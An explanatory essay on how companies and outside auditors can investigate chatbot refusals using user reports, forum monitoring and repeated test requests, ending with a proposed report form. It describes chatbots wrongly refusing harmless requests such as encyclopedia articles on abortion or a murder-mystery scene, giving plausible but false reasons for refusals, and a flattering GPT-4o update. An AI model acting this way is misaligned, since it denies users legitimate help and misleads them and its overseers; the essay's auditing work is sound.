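Grouping reports can also reveal who is affected. Doctors first thought heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was a problem among patients in general, but researchers who later analyzed the VAERS reports found that it appeared to be limited to younger men. Similarly, a faulty refusal might affect only people who write in one language or work in one profession, and a company that looked only at its overall refusal rate would miss it.

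Finally, staff should test the chatbot directly by sending the request many times with and without the suspected cause. The user's theory helps them choose what to vary. If the test contradicts the theory, staff still need to find out why the chatbot refused.

### Ordinary users as auditors

Users sometimes do much of this oversight work themselves. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how people detect and investigate harmful behavior in systems they use every day. In its account, someone notices a problem and tells others, and together they form and test hypotheses, which may lead to a remedy. The hypotheses usually come from folk theories. None of the paper's 15 cases is about chatbot refusals, but several involve the same difficulty of working out a hidden cause from visible results.

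The best-known case began in 2020, when a Twitter user posted a picture of a video call with a darker-skinned colleague. Twitter's automatic cropping showed only the lighter-skinned user. The user swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result. Other people then tried a long image with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie was the reason, a user swapped the tie colors, and the preview still showed McConnell.

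These were good tests because each changed only one thing. Twitter, which had said it tested the system for bias before using it, promised to rely less on automatic cropping. But a few pictures could not show how often the algorithm favored lighter skin. Shen and colleagues distinguish problems that a single example proves, such as Google Photos labelling Black people "gorillas", from claims of bias that require many comparisons. Similarly, one confirmed case would prove a problem if a chatbot withheld a crisis line's number from a suicidal user, but testing the claim that it refuses one party's supporters more often would require many matched requests.

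Two other cases show that publicity is a poor guide to whether users are right. Small business owners believed that Yelp hid favorable reviews of businesses that declined to advertise. They discussed and tested the theory on Yelp's forum, and plaintiffs filed almost 700 lawsuits, but nobody proved the bias and the suits failed. Booking.com users noticed that a hotel given the lowest mark for everything still scored 2.5 out of 10. A researcher confirmed this, but the case got little attention. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

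Shen and colleagues suggest that the Yelp case spread further because people's livelihoods were at stake and they had somewhere to talk. A forum lets people compare evidence, but it also lets a theory spread faster than the evidence for it. The researchers started with prominent cases they already knew, so their collection can't show how often everyday audits find a real fault.

### Monitoring a forum

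Researchers can also look for patterns that no individual user has noticed. For *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, a team at the University of California, Berkeley collected 137,154 posts that 89,346 users made on the main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025.

The researchers derived the topics from the posts instead of choosing them in advance. They converted each post into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds each list from a few reusable components called features. The network had 128 features but could use only four per post, so posts on the same subject tended to share features. A language model then read examples and named each feature, for instance "login problems". The researchers set aside 42 features, mostly because they were too general or concerned images or product releases. The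 language model labelled which posts contained each of the other 86.

Two of these features concerned emotional engagement. The share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7 percent in January 2023 to 3.0 percent in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6 percent to a peak of 3.8 percent in April 2025. Both began to climb around May 13, 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. However, the researchers allowed the trend lines to bend only on 12 major release dates, so they can't separate the effect of GPT-4o from the effects of other changes, such as the memory feature that arrived in April 2024.

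To find out how early someone could have noticed the rise, the researchers replayed the posts in order through a monitoring method they call PuLSE. It raises an alert when the existing features no longer describe new posts well, and the researchers then train a new set. It also raises an alert when a feature they have chosen to watch has become more than 5 percent more common than before.

The second alert works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and each day multiplies it by

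1 + λ(x − m),

where x is the share of that day's posts with the feature, m is the past share plus 5 percent, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, set using earlier days only. If the feature has not really grown past m, the bets are not expected to make money, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most 10 percent. The monitor therefore raises an alert at 10. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 10 percent while watching three features, it waits until one of the stakes reaches 30.

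This makes the method cautious but slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subject's share doubles overnight from 2 to 4 percent. Then m is 2.1 percent, and even the largest bet multiplies the stake by only 1.019 a day, so the stake takes about 120 days to reach 10. A company that needs to detect a harmful change within days must also use a faster method.

In the replay, the alert for emotional reliance on ChatGPT came on October 29, 2024, if the researchers watched three features, and on October 20 if they watched only the one for emotional reliance. They knew in hindsight which feature to watch, but even with the threshold raised enough to watch all 64 features in that version, the alert would have come by December 17. Someone would still have had to recognize its importance among any other alerts. The quality of the features mattered more, since the monitor never raised an alert about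 therapy with the first set, which was trained on posts up to March 2023.

The researchers say the alert came months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect. That is fair if acknowledging it means treating it as something already happening to users on a large scale. OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance as a possible risk in GPT-4o's system card in August 2024. It published a study of emotional reliance in March 2025 and withdrew an overly flattering update in April. Sam Altman said in August 2025 that the company had been tracking such use "for the past year or so", so OpenAI may have known by the time of the alert. The warning would have been more valuable to outsiders, who had no access to usage data.

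### Complaints about updates and talk about how models work

The same data contain trends that bear more directly on complaints and folk theories.

| Subject | Earlier share of posts | Later share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration with product updates | 2.4% (January 2023) | 7.8% (November 2025) |
| Removal of GPT-4o and loss of control | 0.3% (January 2023) | 7.6% (August 2025) |
| Recent drops in quality | 3.9% (November 2023) | 5.0% (November 2025) |
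| How language models represent knowledge | 3.3% (January 2023) | 1.3% (November 2025) |
| Jailbreak prompts or techniques | 3.8% (March 2023) | 0.4% (November 2025) |

The growth in complaints is uncertain, because none of the first three trends remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 86 features. The declines in discussion of how models work and in jailbreak prompts did remain significant. The labels are also imperfect. GPT-4o did not exist in January 2023, so the 0.3 percent for that month must be posts about some other loss of control, or labeling mistakes.

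The researchers think people talk less about how ChatGPT works because they have come to take it for granted. Users may still have just as many folk theories. Someone who writes "they ruined it again" has a theory about the company, even if the post contains nothing about language models. Jailbreakers may also have moved to other forums or stopped finding their tricks worth posting.

Complaints are a poor measure of how many people use a product in a particular way. In the week after GPT-5's release, 1,332 of 4,898 Reddit posts expressed frustration with the product version, objected to the loss of GPT-4o or reported missing conversations. At least 406 of these, or 30 percent, involved emotional engagement, yet OpenAI's economists found that 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages were about companionship or social and emotional issues. The researchers take the difference as a sign of how much these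 users cared. It could also mean these users are more likely to post on Reddit.

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and the sample leaves out deleted posts and posts with fewer than two comments. A rule change on the forum in mid-2024 probably reduced posts about users' own projects, so a trend can reflect moderators' decisions. The figures are also shares, so a burst of posts on one subject lowers the shares of the others. A few prolific users did not dominate the data, though. The average user posted about 1.5 times in three years, and only 32 people posted more than 50 times.

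### Repeating the same requests

An audit can measure refusals without waiting for anyone to complain. Dai and colleagues set up a system that sends the same Wikipedia articles to the same models every two weeks and publishes the results. The articles cover 421 topics, and the researchers froze the version of each one, so any change in the refusal rate has to come from the company's system or from chance.

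In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent, but the rise came from only two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-4.1's rate reached 30 percent the following week. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the article "Abortion" 100 times, it openly refused 88 times and failed in less obvious ways to repeat the text the other 12 times.

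GPT-5's refusals rose while Texas legislators were debating a bill, passed on September 3, to allow private lawsuits over abortion pills. The researchers considered whether OpenAI had reacted to the debate, but they presented this as speculation and kept it separate from the measured rise in refusals. Someone handling a user's complaint should likewise treat the user's theory as speculation and keep it separate from the behavior the user reports.

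Cost limits how often auditors can repeat requests. One round cost about $10 for DeepSeek in two languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Weekly rounds would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year, and sending every request 100 times would raise that to more than a million dollars. It makes more sense to send most requests once and repeat those whose answers seem to have changed. Users' complaints can help auditors choose which to repeat.

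Complaints can also point to what the audit misses. The system recognizes refusals by a list of phrases such as "I can't repeat", and the researchers needed an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. It doesn't count replies that shorten or alter the text without saying so. All its requests ask the chatbot to repeat an encyclopedia article, which few people want from a chatbot. The requests also go through the programming interface, so they may not trigger safeguards that exist only in the app.

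### How reports mislead

A popular theory affects what people notice and report. The Twitter user who discovered the cropping problem had just been posting about a video service that failed to recognize a colleague's darker skin, so they were already thinking about racial bias. That suspicion led to the discovery of a real problem, but suspicions can also distort complaint counts. Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses 100 questions about elections and 100 about medicines each week. If a rumor about political censorship leads users to report 30 percent of the election refusals, compared with 3 percent of the medicine refusals, the company gets 30 complaints about elections and three about medicines. The election problem appears ten times worse, although the chatbot makes the same number of mistakes on both topics.

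Staff can check for this by testing the chatbot on topics that nobody is complaining about and by comparing reports from before and after the rumor began. Asking for more reports of election refusals would make the imbalance worse.

Complaints about a faulty filter can fall because people stop asking the questions it blocks. Suppose the filter blocks 1,000 harmless questions a month, each from a different person, and 5 percent of those people complain, making 50 complaints. If 400 of the 1,000 people then stop asking about the subject, the filter will block 600 questions the next month and the company will get 30 complaints, a 40 percent drop, even though the filter is just as faulty. The company should therefore also track how many people ask about the subject and keep sending its own test requests.

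Social media is also biased toward problems that make entertaining posts. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that the flattering version of GPT-4o was easy to mock and affected nearly everyone, which helped the complaints spread. A false refusal that affects only people asking about a rare disease is unlikely to go viral.

A user report that relies on the chatbot's explanation of its own refusal adds no evidence about the cause, because chatbots often give plausible but false reasons. If 50 users report that the chatbot gave "a new filter" as the reason, staff have evidence of 50 refusals and of a common explanation, but not of a filter. The agreement may come from the model's training or from users asking the same leading question. Discarding these reports would still be a mistake, because the refusals may be real.

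### A report form

A good form makes these problems easier to spot. The form below would suit a company, a regulator or an independent group. The example uses the murder-mystery party.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The exact text, plus any earlier messages or files | "Write a scene in which a dinner guest is poisoned, for a murder-mystery party" |
| Reply | The exact text, including any notice or error | "I can't help with that." |
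| Time | Date, time and time zone | December 3, 2026, 7:40 p.m., London |
| Product and model shown | The names on the screen, or "none shown" | Phone app, no model shown |
| Repeats | Further attempts with the same words in new conversations, and how many the chatbot refused | 5 attempts, 3 refused |
| Earlier reports | Whether the user had already heard of the problem, and where | No |
| Chatbot's explanation | Anything it said about the cause, with the exact question | Did not ask |
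| User's theory | Why the user thinks it happened (optional) | "The word 'poisoned' is banned" |

The repeats field should not include the original refusal. Without that refusal there would be no report, so counting it would inflate the estimated refusal rate. In the example, the best estimate is three out of five, or 60 percent, rather than four out of six. Users should be able to enter zero repeats, since otherwise only the most persistent would report anything. Attempts with different wording belong in a separate report.

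The model field records the model name the user saw, which may differ from the model that answered. A company can check the name against its own logs and fill in the time automatically. An outside group has to rely on the user, so it should ask for a screenshot. Some requests will contain medical details or other people's names, so users need to be able to remove these and mark where they did.

The user's theory comes last in the report so that it has less influence on how they describe the refusal. Staff should group reports by the other fields before reading the theories, so that the theories don't influence the grouping. They can then use the theory to plan a test, in this case by sending the request 20 times with "poisoned" and 20 times with "killed". If the chatbot refuses both versions about equally often, the test doesn't support the theory that "poisoned" is a banned word. The report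 should stay open, because the chatbot is still refusing a harmless request.
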